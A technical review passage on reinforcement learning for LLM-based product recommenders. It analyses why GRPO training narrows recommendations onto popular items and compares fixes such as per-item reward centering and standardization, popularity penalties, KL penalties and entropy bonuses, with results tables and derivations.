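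The best-supported findings concern length and repetition within a single text, which are different from giving many users the same text. They include *CoRe*'s paired retraining, the MMI ablation, and a result from outside recommendation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a story-writing model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training directly on its own grading. A different training method brought it down to 7.52, so reinforcement learning does not have to increase repetition. The most direct evidence of convergence on the same phrases across texts is Baidu's report, which describes the problem without measuring its size.

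### Items whose names share a prefix

Item policies have their own word-level problem when item names share tokens. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (Ding, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of names that begin "BrandX-A" and "BrandX-B". Rewarding one item in the A range raises the probability of "A" after "BrandX", which helps every other item in that range. It also lowers the probability of "B", since the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1. If "A" and "B" start at 50% each and repeated rewards for A items raise "A" to 90%, every item in the B range becomes a fifth as likely, even if the policy never generated a B item during training.

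Exposure collapse can happen without shared tokens. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it also happened to policies with Atomic IDs, which share no tokens. But shared tokens may make it worse. On sports, the collapse was deeper with Semantic IDs, even though those runs used a tenth of the learning rate. The two kinds of policy also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

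Ding and colleagues' method, RISER, limits updates to individual tokens in two ways. The first is to shrink updates to tokens that involve no choice. If only one token can follow "BrandX-A-" in the catalogue, changing its probability doesn't help the policy learn which item to recommend. RISER finds these tokens with a prefix tree and multiplies their updates by a factor below 1. Tokens at a branching point, such as "A" and "B", and the last token of each name keep their full weight.

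The second limit restrains the branching tokens when their updates become too strong. For each token t in groups where at least one candidate was correct, RISER computes

Cov(t) = (log π(t) − mean log π) · (A(t) − mean A)

The result is large when the policy gives the token a high probability and the token has a high advantage, as "A" would after many rewards for A items. It is also positive when both the probability and the advantage are below average. RISER selects the tokens with the largest results and adds a penalty of β · |log(π_new / π_old)| for each, which grows as the token's probability moves away from its value when the policy generated the candidates. An ordinary KL penalty would restrain all tokens, but this one applies only to the selected tokens.

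Ding and colleagues added the parts of RISER one at a time on Amazon games data, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,000 test cases.

| Training | HR@10 | Hits in 5,000 cases | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0714 | 357 | 0.0444 |
| + GRPO | 0.0822 | 411 | 0.0539 |
| + fewer repeated candidates, no length penalty | 0.0854 | 427 | 0.0561 |
| + limit on high-covariance tokens | 0.0868 | 434 | 0.0573 |
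| + lower weight for tokens without a choice | 0.0896 | 448 | 0.0582 |
| + learning from groups with no correct item | 0.0902 | 451 | 0.0598 |

The two token limits together added 21 hits, compared with 54 from GRPO. Gains this small could partly be chance, although NDCG@10 also rose at each step. Training was also steadier with RISER. The policy's entropy held and its accuracy for the first-ranked item kept improving, whereas with GRPO alone, entropy fell quickly in the first 400 training steps and accuracy fluctuated.

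For users whose next item was outside the most popular fifth, RISER's HR@10 was 126% higher than after supervised fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues did not make this comparison with plain GRPO, so the improvement may owe more to the reward than to the token limits. The reward was positive for the correct item and negative for everything else, so the policy could not earn a positive reward by recommending a popular but incorrect item. Whether the same limits would slow a collapse under a collaborative reward is untested.

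## Correcting the reward item by item

If the item mean contributes to the collapse, subtracting it from the reward is an obvious remedy. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Per-item centering removes the item mean completely, as in the runs that gave it a weight of 0. Per-item standardization also divides by how much the item's score varies between users. Neither method requires retraining the scorer or changing GRPO.

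### The two algorithms

Before reinforcement learning starts, the frozen scorer rates every item in the catalogue for the same 4,000 sampled histories used to compute the item means. For each item, the team stores the mean score m(i) and, for standardization, the standard deviation σ(i).

During training, the scorer grades each generated item as before, and a short formula turns the score r(u, i) into the reward:

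centered reward = r(u, i) − m(i)

standardized reward = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(σ(i), s₀)

The floor s₀ prevents small score differences from producing large rewards for items whose scores hardly vary. Without it, an item with a standard deviation of 0.1 would get a reward of 5 for scoring half a point above its mean. Li and colleagues set the floor at the tenth percentile of the catalogue's standard deviations, which is 1.65 on beauty and 0.74 on sports.

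The preparation takes little compute because SASRec scores the whole catalogue in one pass per history, and far fewer histories would be enough. On beauty with Semantic IDs, centering left 1,823 distinct top-1 items when the means came from 500 histories, 1,830 with 4,000 and 1,847 with 16,000.

### The four candidates again

With the item means removed, the four products for the bearded shopper earn rewards of 0, −0.5, 3 and 0.

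| Candidate | Original score | Advantage | Centered reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 8 | 1.07 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Hand cream | 6.5 | 0.39 | −0.5 | −0.81 |
| Beard oil | 6 | 0.17 | 3 | 1.71 |
| Nail file | 2 | −1.63 | 0 | −0.45 |

GRPO now reinforces only the beard oil. Centering also stops GRPO from reinforcing the shampoo through other shoppers. If a shopper's four residuals are all zero, the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update, whereas the original scores would have favoured the shampoo again.

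The nail file originally scored 6 points less than the shampoo, but after centering, both products get the same push. This loses the information that most people would rather have the shampoo.

Standardization matters when some items' scores vary more than others'. Suppose the beard oil's scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the policy also generates a moustache wax with a residual of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Centering gives the beard oil the higher reward, 3 to 2, but standardization gives the wax the higher reward, 2 to 1, because its score is more standard deviations above its mean. Items with widely varying scores can have very large residuals for the users they suit, so a policy trained on centered rewards can still increase its reward by favouring them. This seems to happen on sports with Semantic IDs, where the average first recommendation was at the 91st percentile of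 the catalogue for score variation after training on the original scores, the 86th after centering and the 71st after standardization.

### Why centering is more than noise reduction

Reinforcement learning methods often subtract a baseline from the reward to make updates less noisy. As Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, this leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline is the same for every action the policy could take. In a recommender, that means a baseline b(u) that depends on the user but not on the item. Its average contribution is

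Σ π(i | u) · b(u) · ∇ log π(i | u) = b(u) · ∇ Σ π(i | u) = 0

where the sums run over all items. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The item mean does depend on the item, so its contribution does not vanish:

Σ π(i | u) · m(i) · ∇ log π(i | u) = ∇ Σ π(i | u) · m(i)

The right-hand side is the direction that raises the average item mean of the policy's recommendations. Subtracting m(i) from the reward removes this term from the gradient. Methods that use such a baseline only to reduce noise have to add the term back, but centering leaves it out deliberately. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the formula describes it only approximately.

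### Results and costs

The table gives the results of training on SASRec's original scores, then on centered rewards, then on standardized rewards.

| Setting | Distinct top-1 items | Coverage of top ten | Gini | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 837 → 1,830 → 1,915 | 0.404 → 0.577 → 0.593 | 0.947 → 0.879 → 0.872 | 0.0843 → 0.0813 → 0.0818 |
| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 544 → 829 → 874 | 0.237 → 0.316 → 0.326 | 0.962 → 0.943 → 0.940 | 0.0888 → 0.0904 → 0.0903 |
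| Sports, Semantic IDs | 169 → 699 → 1,652 | 0.152 → 0.270 → 0.436 | 0.990 → 0.971 → 0.930 | 0.0418 → 0.0433 → 0.0464 |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 168 → 266 → 366 | 0.083 → 0.108 → 0.130 | 0.990 → 0.985 → 0.980 | 0.0496 → 0.0506 → 0.0513 |

Both corrections improved every exposure measure in every setting, and standardization always did better than centering. With standardization, the sports model using Semantic IDs had almost twice as many distinct top-1 items as at the SFT start. The sports model using Atomic IDs still had 21% fewer, but that drop no longer counts as exposure collapse.

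The corrections do not remove the preference for popular items that the policy learned by imitation. After standardization, the average first recommendation ranked between the 79th and 94th percentiles by item mean, depending on the setting, and was within about five points of the SFT starting point in each case.

In three of the four settings, accuracy rose along with variety. The largest gain was on sports with Semantic IDs, where about 90 more users had their hidden item in the top ten with standardization than with the original scores. This recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the original scores. Users who wanted middling items gained the most. In the same setting, the number who got their item rose from about 41 to 113, compared with 93 at the SFT start. With Atomic IDs, these users also did better than under the original scores, but worse than at the SFT start.

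On beauty with Semantic IDs, centering lowered HR@10 from 0.0843 to 0.0813, so about 47 fewer users got their item. The drop was significant on every seed. Standardization lowered HR@10 to 0.0818, which was significantly below the SFT start but not significantly below the run on the original scores. The losses fell on users who wanted very popular items, whose HR@10 dropped from 0.1556 to 0.1416 under standardization. Users who wanted moderately popular items gained about 57 hits under standardization, but all other users together lost about 96, for a net loss of about 39. A team that cannot accept this loss could keep half of the item mean, which avoided it in this setting.

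A corrected score is not necessarily the best reward available. The rule-based reward of Kong and colleagues had a higher HR@10 than either correction in every setting except sports with Atomic IDs.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with their three other scorers. Both corrections increased the number of distinct top-1 items in all sixteen combinations of scorer, catalogue and identifier, and standardization increased it more than centering did in fourteen. With the two-tower model on sports with Semantic IDs, standardization raised the number from 412 to 3,079 but lowered HR@10 from 0.0475 to 0.0392, so about 163 fewer users had a hit. The policy then ranked more distinct items first than the two-tower model itself, which ranks 2,191 first. A large increase in variety can therefore mean that the correction has discarded useful information, and a team should check accuracy before treating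 it as an improvement.

This problem was minor for the two additional language models, which were tested on beauty with Semantic IDs. Standardization raised the number of distinct top-1 items from 648 to 1,452 for the larger Qwen model and from 560 to 1,173 for Llama, while HR@10 changed by less than 0.001.

### Gradual removal and the floor

A cautious team might start with the original score and phase the correction in. Li and colleagues tested this with the reward

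r(u, i) − min(1, t/T) · m(i)

where t is the current training step and T is the step at which the correction reaches full strength. With T = 200 in a run of 400 steps, the policy recovered 70% to 71% of centering's gain in distinct top-1 items with Semantic IDs, but only 38% to 42% with Atomic IDs. With T = 400, it recovered 19% to 39%.

Part of this shortfall is expected because a gradual correction removes less of the item mean overall. With T = 200, it removes about 75% on average over the run, so it should be compared with a constant removal of 75%. The constant version kept more items in every setting, for example 765 against 662 on beauty with Atomic IDs. The 400-step version also did worse than a constant removal of 50%. Early training on the original score therefore does damage that the later steps do not fully reverse. This may be because a narrowed policy generates fewer of the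 neglected items, so the corrected reward has fewer chances to reinforce them.

The one advantage of gradual removal was a higher HR@10 on sports with Semantic IDs, where the 200-step version scored 0.0450, compared with 0.0433 for full centering and 0.0439 for a constant removal of 75%. For most purposes, though, a constant partial correction is simpler and keeps more variety.

The choice of floor mattered less. Li and colleagues tried standardization with no floor and with floors at the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Every version kept more distinct top-1 items than centering in every setting, and within a setting the choice of floor changed HR@10 by at most 0.0008. The floor had a clear effect on variety only in sports, where the number of distinct top-1 items with Semantic IDs fell from 1,709 with no floor to 1,167 with a floor at the 75th percentile.

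That highest floor also helps explain why standardization works. With it, the residuals of three quarters of the catalogue are divided by the same number, which has no effect under GRPO, and only the quarter of items with the most variable scores have their residuals shrunk further. On sports with Semantic IDs, this still gave almost half the improvement over centering that standardization gave without a floor. Much of the benefit therefore comes from restraining highly variable items, not just from boosting stable ones.

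### Subtracting popularity instead

A simpler correction needs only a count of past interactions. Petrov and Macdonald (2024), in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that builds a recommendation list one item at a time, with the reward

R = Σ [ y_k / log(k + 1) − λ · freq(k) ]

Here y_k is 1 if the item in position k is the one the user wanted and 0 otherwise, freq(k) is that item's frequency in the training data, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

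A popularity penalty needs tuning for each catalogue, because the same weight had quite different effects on the two datasets. On film ratings from MovieLens, a weight of 3 made the recommended items 6% less popular on average and lowered NDCG@10 by about 1%, compared with training on accuracy alone. On games from Steam, it made them 33% less popular and lowered NDCG@10 by about 4%. A weight of 6 lowered NDCG@10 by 17% on MovieLens and 38% on Steam.

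Li and colleagues adapted the idea to SASRec by subtracting λ times each item's popularity rank from its score, with ranks scaled from 0 (least popular) to 1 (most popular). The table shows the number of distinct top-1 items, with HR@10 in brackets, for this penalty and for a per-user standardization.

| Reward | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
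|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 837 (0.0843) | 544 (0.0888) | 169 (0.0418) | 168 (0.0496) |
| Popularity penalty, weight 1 | 1,124 (0.0855) | 630 (0.0896) | 276 (0.0446) | 194 (0.0500) |
| Popularity penalty, weight 3 | 1,377 (0.0852) | 729 (0.0902) | 349 (0.0447) | 214 (0.0504) |
| Per-user standardization | 699 (0.0821) | 524 (0.0884) | 205 (0.0414) | 172 (0.0492) |
| Per-item centering | 1,830 (0.0813) | 829 (0.0904) | 699 (0.0433) | 266 (0.0506) |

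The penalty kept fewer items than centering in all four settings. But with Semantic IDs it was more accurate, and on beauty it restored both the variety and the accuracy of the SFT starting point. A weight of 3 gave results close to removing half of the item mean, so the penalty may simply have been a weaker correction. Only two weights were tested, and a larger one might have matched centering's variety.

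There are still reasons to prefer the item mean. It is on the same scale as the score, so a team does not have to guess a weight. It also captures items that score well with everyone for reasons other than sales. A penalty based on rank barely separates the items at the top. With a weight of 3, the reward changes by only 0.03 points between the 99th and 100th percentiles, although the top 1% of items by mean account for a good part of the collapse.

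### Why standardizing each user's scores does little

The per-user version comes from HiLaR, a recommender that Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation*. HiLaR also standardizes SASRec's scores, but it uses the mean μ(u) and standard deviation σ(u) of one user's scores across many items:

r′(u, i) = clip( (r(u, i) − μ(u)) / σ(u), −3, 3 )

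The clipping replaces anything above 3 with 3 and anything below −3 with −3.

Leaving the clipping aside, this formula has the form r′ = a · r + b, where a = 1/σ(u) and b = −μ(u)/σ(u). Both numbers are the same for all sixteen candidates in a group, because these all belong to one user. The group's mean changes from r̄ to a · r̄ + b and its standard deviation from s to a · s, so the new advantage is

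A′ = (a · r + b − a · r̄ − b) / (a · s) = (r − r̄) / s = A

GRPO therefore cancels any shift or positive rescaling that applies to all of one user's scores, so the shampoo still scores higher than the beard oil. Per-item centering shifts scores by amounts that differ between candidates, which GRPO does not cancel.

Only the clipping can make a real difference, and it can make things worse. If the bearded shopper's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 across the catalogue, the four candidates standardize to 4, 3.25, 3 and 1. Clipping turns these into 3, 3, 3 and 1, so the three best products get the same reward. In the experiments, per-user standardization slightly increased the number of distinct top-1 items on sports and reduced it on beauty, while HR@10 fell a little in all four settings.

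This test did not cover HiLaR as a whole. Hu and colleagues add the standardized score to rewards for matching the target title and for useful intermediate reasoning. Standardization keeps the SASRec term from getting too much weight in the sum for users whose scores are widely spread, but it was not designed to offset an item's general appeal.

### The likeness to pointwise mutual information

Centering resembles PMI, which also discounts what is common everywhere. (The MMI reward for explanations was based on the average of this quantity.) In the formula that Cheng derives for an ideal scorer, subtracting an item's average score removes the popularity term completely and leaves

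PMI(c, i) − (average PMI of item i) + (a constant for history c)

GRPO cancels the constant, so the centered reward differs from PMI by the item's average PMI. This difference can be large.

In the earlier example, the shampoo and the beard oil had equal sales. Every user was equally likely to buy the shampoo next, but one user in ten was far more likely than the rest to buy the beard oil.

| | PMI | Centered reward |
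|---|---|---|
| Shampoo, any user | 0 | 0 |
| Beard oil, user with a beard | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Beard oil, other users | −2.3 | −0.45 |

Both measures favour the beard oil for the right user, but centering favours it more strongly. Centering also penalises the policy much less for showing beard oil to someone without a beard. An item's average PMI across users is never above zero, and it is lower for items with specialised appeal, so subtracting it raises the scores of those items more. This could contribute to centering's loss of accuracy on beauty, although no experiment has compared the two rewards directly.

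PMI tends to give its highest values to rare events, and centering may share this weakness. A scorer has little data on an item that sold ten times, so a large residual for it could easily be an error. Standardization has no exact counterpart in PMI. The usual normalised form of PMI divides by a term that depends on how rare the pair is, not on how much an item's score varies between users.

Neither measure is enough to predict what people will choose next, because that also depends on popularity. Cheng ranked items using scores that exclude popularity and tested how much of it to add back. Adding back a quarter produced 60% of the NDCG gain from adding back all of it, with a quarter of the loss in coverage.

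### When items and tastes change

Li and colleagues computed the item means once and kept them fixed. That suits a short experiment with a frozen scorer, but a shop's customers and catalogue change. If a shop estimates the means in winter, a sunscreen's mean may be too low by summer, when more histories contain beach products and the scorer rates sunscreen highly for most people. Its centered reward will then be positive for nearly everyone, which brings back the shared preference that centering was meant to remove. New products also have no stored mean.

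In all three datasets examined by *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021), item popularity, measured as each item's share of interactions, drifted further from its starting distribution over time. Cheng found almost 30 separate patterns in 30 days of item popularity on Alibaba. Much of that variation must be noise, though, since the data contain only about 15,300 views a day for 20,000 items.

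Such changes have hurt other popularity corrections. *Robust Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift* (2023) tested several existing corrections on data split by time, and none was as accurate as the uncorrected models. For centering, recomputing the means regularly partly addresses the problem and takes only a few hundred passes through the scorer, but it doesn't correct a scorer whose information about users is out of date.

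Centering also subtracts the same amount for every user, although people differ in how much they like popular things. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) argues that a correction should follow each person's taste for popular items as it changes. Centering preserves some of these differences between users because it removes only an item's appeal to the average user. If the scorer rates bestsellers higher for a particular user than for the average user, they have positive residuals and still earn a reward.

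### Whether users want wider exposure

The number of distinct top-1 items describes everyone's recommendations together, while a shopper notices only whether their own list fits. The evidence on how showing less popular items affects that fit is mixed. Klimashevskaia and colleagues review user studies in which even small shifts towards rarely chosen items quickly made recommendations seem less useful and reduced trust. In a 53-day trial reported in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), people clicked on 65.4% of standard recommendations and 62.1% of more diverse ones. Participants could switch the diverse mode on and off, so the gap may partly reflect who used it and when. *Beyond Centralization* concludes that diversity works best as an option that users control.

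Averages can hide large differences between users. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) divided film viewers into three groups by how many popular films they had watched. No group's recommendations matched its interest in popular films, but viewers with niche tastes fared worst because the systems kept recommending hits to them. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that more novelty stops helping at a point that varies between users. Both findings favour matching recommendations more closely to each user over pushing everyone equally towards obscure items.

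Wider exposure can also be a by-product of good matching. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, found that the company's current system led people to watch a much wider range of titles than simpler systems would. The paper treats varied viewing as a sign of long-term satisfaction, but makes no precise claim about how much users gain.

The experiments by Li and colleagues used only past purchases, so they cannot show whether shoppers would welcome the corrected recommendations. The improved accuracy for users who wanted middling items is the best sign that some would. Past purchases may also undervalue the corrections. In the Netflix study, recommending a title to an average user tripled the chance that they would watch it. Shoppers may likewise have failed to buy suitable products because the shop never showed them, and an HR@10 test counts every such product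 as a miss.

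## KL penalties and other limits on how far the model moves

Rather than correct the reward, developers more often limit how far the policy can move from a reference model, usually the SFT model it started from. The standard limit is a KL penalty. Whether it prevents the policy from collapsing onto popular words or items depends on the penalty's weight, β, and on what the reference model already recommends.

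### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one user, let q(i) be the reference model's probability for item i, p(i) the policy's probability and r(i) the score. The objective is

Σ p(i) · r(i) − β · Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation needs a multiplier λ for that constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(i) is zero:

r(i) − β · (log(p(i) / q(i)) + 1) − λ = 0

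Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = q(i) · exp(r(i) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, use this formula to steer a recommender and prove that the optimum is unique. Z cancels when one compares two items, a and b:

p(a) / p(b) = q(a) / q(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model recommends a popular shampoo to the bearded shopper with probability 0.2 and a suitable beard oil with probability 0.02. The shampoo scores 2, the beard oil 3 and everything else 0.

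| β | Odds of shampoo to beard oil | Shampoo | Beard oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 2,200 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so the policy also keeps that model's faults. The reference here is the SFT model, which already favours items that score well with everyone.

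With a weak penalty, the optimal policy recommends the item that the scorer ranks first for each shopper. Li and colleagues trained policies with a β of 0.001 that ended up far from this optimum, since their recommendations were much less varied than SASRec's.

A medium penalty can increase the popular item's share. At β = 1, the shampoo's probability nearly triples because it takes probability from all the items that score 0. The beard oil overtakes the shampoo only when β falls below about 0.43. Tuning β therefore doesn't simply trade reward against variety.

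### Why a tenfold penalty changed so little

Li and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01 and repeated the training on SASRec's scores.

| Setting | Distinct top-1 items | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 837 → 847 | 0.0843 → 0.0843 |
| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 544 → 543 | 0.0888 → 0.0887 |
| Sports, Semantic IDs | 169 → 192 | 0.0418 → 0.0426 |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 168 → 169 | 0.0496 → 0.0497 |

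The largest gain, 23 items, is about 3% of what the policy had lost in that setting.

The size of the penalty explains most of this. Tan and colleagues write out the update that GRPO applies to each token, leaving aside clipping. Its strength is

A + β · (π_ref / π − 1)

where A is the advantage, π the policy's probability for the token and π_ref the reference's. Once training has made a token more likely than it was under the reference, the bracket lies between −1 and 0, so the penalty pulls back with a strength of at most β. In the earlier four-candidate example, the shampoo had an advantage of 1.07. Even the larger penalty could cancel no more than 1% of that push.

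The penalty is stronger for tokens that have become rare. If a token is a hundred times less likely than under the reference, the bracket is 99, and at β = 0.01 the pull is almost 1. But the policy seldom generates such a token, so it seldom receives this correction. Suppose each item is one token and the policy samples items in proportion to their probabilities. An item whose advantage is steadily −0.8 then stops falling when its probability reaches

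π = π_ref · β / (0.8 + β)

That is 1/81 of its starting probability at β = 0.01 and 1/801 at β = 0.001. Either penalty can keep an item from vanishing but can't keep it in first place. The protection is probably even weaker with beam search, because an item far down the ranking rarely enters the group.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much variety the shop's recommendations lose. Suppose a user's two most likely items are a niche product at 0.11 and a bestseller at 0.10, and training swaps these probabilities. The user's first recommendation changes, but the divergence is only about 0.001 nats. Li and colleagues measured a much larger divergence, 0.47, in a beauty run with Atomic IDs and a tenth of the usual learning rate, yet that run lost only 9% of its distinct top-1 items. The penalty is an average over separate users, so it is the same whether training moves a thousand users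 to one bestseller or, by the same amounts, to a thousand different products.

None of this shows what a larger penalty would do. Both coefficients are tiny compared with advantages of around 1, and they lead to practically the same optimum. GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, so if that deviation is 2, a β of 0.01 acts roughly like 0.02 on the original scale. A one-point lead then multiplies an item's odds by e⁵⁰. A β of 0.1 or 1 might preserve much more variety, and a large enough β would preserve all the variety of the initial SFT model by preventing any learning. It is still unknown whether some value in between improves accuracy without narrowing the recommendations.

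### Larger penalties and moving references

Tan and colleagues tried a wider range of coefficients (0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) on industrial products. They measured only accuracy, which was generally better with smaller values. They suggest that a large β restricts learning too much and a very small one makes it too aggressive, and they settled on 0.001. This is useful guidance for the reward they used, an exact-match reward with a ranking penalty, because moving away from the reference then usually means moving towards items people chose. That isn't assured with a collaborative score, so the best β for it could be larger.

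They also updated the reference model during training by blending newer versions of the policy into it, because a policy learning a new domain may need to move far from its starting point.

The formula for the optimum shows what this does. Suppose the policy reaches its optimum, becomes the new reference, and trains again with the same scores and the same β. After k rounds,

p(i) ∝ q(i) · exp(k · r(i) / β)

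which is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k. In the shampoo example, ten rounds at β = 10 give odds of 3.7 to 1, and a hundred rounds give 1 to 2,200. Real training does not reach the optimum in each round, and Tan and colleagues updated the reference gradually, but the direction is the same. A penalty with a moving reference limits how fast the policy moves, while the total distance can keep growing.

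In *GARDO*, a paper on image generation, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue for updating the reference model during training and applying the KL penalty to only some outputs. A fixed reference is usually worse than the model that training could produce, so penalising every output slows learning and discourages new solutions. In a toy problem with several separate clusters of high reward, a large β kept the model from improving and a small one made it collapse onto too few clusters. They found that they could prevent reward hacking by penalising only the outputs with the least trustworthy rewards, about 10% of each batch.

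GARDO finds suspicious outputs by comparing the main reward model with two others. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on the main reward but only 40% and 50% on the other two. GARDO flags the image because 95% is far above the other two models' average of 45%.

The same test would probably miss a bestseller. Suppose SASRec ranks the shampoo above 95% of candidates, and two other scorers trained on the same purchases rank it above 93% and 91%. The gap is only 3 points, so the penalty would not apply. All four scorers in the study by Li and colleagues learned from the same histories, and each narrowed the policy. Disagreement between scorers is much less useful for detecting a preference they share than for finding an error that only one of them makes.

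### How true quality changes with distance

The best-known measurements of this trade-off come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the change in true score well:

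R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and the policy becomes worse than the reference beyond about 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the true score. The penalty's effect resembled stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If the result holds for recommenders, a penalty would offer little benefit over a shorter run or a lower learning rate.

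Plotting the number of distinct top-1 items against KL divergence would help test that idea. The curve would show whether different ways of restraining the policy preserve different amounts of variety at the same divergence. Li and colleagues report only one divergence value, which is not enough to draw this curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows theoretically how a KL penalty can fail when the reward equals true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its outputs are no more valuable on average than the reference model's.

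For example, suppose the policy gives probability 0.001 to an output that had probability one in a billion under the reference. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, but if the scorer overrates that output by 10,000 points, the average reward rises by 10. If the scorer's errors were light-tailed, one this large would be far too rare to exploit. With errors that fell off exponentially with a scale of 1 point, an error with a chance of one in a billion would be around 21 points, and the same shift in probability would add only 0.02 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. The language reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

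Scores are bounded in a catalogue of 7,819 items, so the catastrophic case is more relevant to policies that write free text. Bestsellers cause a milder problem. Their advantage is moderate, and the reference model already recommends them often, so moving towards them adds little KL. The reassuring half of the theory also assumes that the shared part of the score is independent of true value, which is not true here.

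### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more outputs. It adds α times the entropy H(p) to the objective. With no KL penalty, the optimum is

p(i) ∝ exp(r(i) / α)

This is the same as a KL penalty with a reference that gives every item equal probability. It removes the SFT model's preference for popular items, but also everything else the model learned from past users.

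Developers can combine the bonus with an ordinary KL penalty. The same derivation as before then gives

log(p(a) / p(b)) = [r(a) − r(b) + β · log(q(a) / q(b))] / (α + β)

The entropy bonus appears only in the denominator, so it brings the two probabilities closer together but cannot change which is larger. In the shampoo example with β = 1, adding a bonus of α = 1 lowers the odds from 3.7 to 1.9, and the shampoo still comes first. At the optimum, therefore, an entropy bonus does not change the number of distinct top-1 items.

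A flatter policy could still help during training, because it generates more varied candidates and so gives GRPO more chances to reinforce an item that suits the user. The benefit is probably smaller with beam search, which already produces sixteen different items.

The larger problem is that the bonus concerns variety within one user's recommendations. The entropy of recommendations across the whole shop has two parts:

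H(items) = H(items | user) + I(items; user)

The last term is the mutual information between items and users, which measures personalisation. Suppose four shoppers each get a different product with certainty. The entropy for each shopper is 0, but the entropy across the shop is log 4, or 1.39 nats, and all of it comes from personalisation. If every shopper has an even chance of getting each of the four products, the shop-wide entropy is still 1.39 nats, but the mutual information is 0. An entropy bonus favours the second policy because it increases only the entropy for each shopper.

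Low entropy is not necessarily a warning sign either. Under Zheng and colleagues' most stable training method, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, while accuracy held up. In explanation models, an entropy term lengthened sentences that a KL term had made too short, but this fixed a problem within each text. Li and colleagues did not test an entropy bonus on the exposure collapse.

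### Continuing to imitate past users

Another way to hold a policy in place is to keep training it on recorded choices. Zheng and colleagues minimise

L = L_RL + 0.1 · L_SFT

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss and L_SFT is the imitation loss on the items users actually chose. They describe the added loss as an anchor that should reduce reward hacking and instability.

The anchor resembles a KL penalty with a different target. If each item is one token, the imitation loss changes an item's raw score by an average of

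0.1 · (share of similar users who chose the item − π)

The KL term in GRPO has the same form as the anchor, but uses β instead of 0.1 and the reference model's probability instead of the users' choices. On this rough comparison, the anchor is a hundred times as strong as the KL penalty in Li and colleagues' main runs. The anchor also pulls the policy towards niche items in proportion to how often users chose them, whereas the SFT model that training starts from tends to give popular items too much probability.

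Even so, the anchor did not stabilise GRPO. Zheng and colleagues ran GRPO training 21 times across two generative recommenders, three Amazon datasets and a set of Steam game reviews. In every run, validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its best value, which was their criterion for stopping. Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), their replacement for GRPO, used the same anchor and never met that criterion. They did not train without the anchor, so its own contribution is unknown.

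The two methods differ in how they limit a single update. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated the group. It clips this ratio in some cases, but not when a token has a negative advantage and has since become more likely. Suppose a token's probability was 0.001 and updates from other prompts have raised it to 0.02. The ratio is 20, so GRPO pushes the token down twenty times as hard as it would at a ratio of 1. GBPO's token-level version divides the current probability by the larger of the old probability and 1 minus the current probability. The result is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02, so the push is about a thousand times weaker than GRPO's.

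This limit mattered most when the reward was closest to a collaborative score. In a further test, Zheng and colleagues replaced their top-five reward with the scorer's graded output, with one run per dataset. The table gives test HR@10 for the best checkpoint.

| Dataset | SFT start | GRPO | GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0682 | 0.0647 | 0.0687 |
| Toys | 0.0583 | 0.0521 | 0.0698 |
| Sports | 0.0391 | 0.0379 | 0.0459 |

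GRPO scored below its starting point on all three datasets, even with the anchor and at its best checkpoint before the crash. Limiting individual updates protected accuracy better than imitation did, but it may not protect variety, because many small updates towards the same bestseller can still add up.

### Guiding the search without retraining

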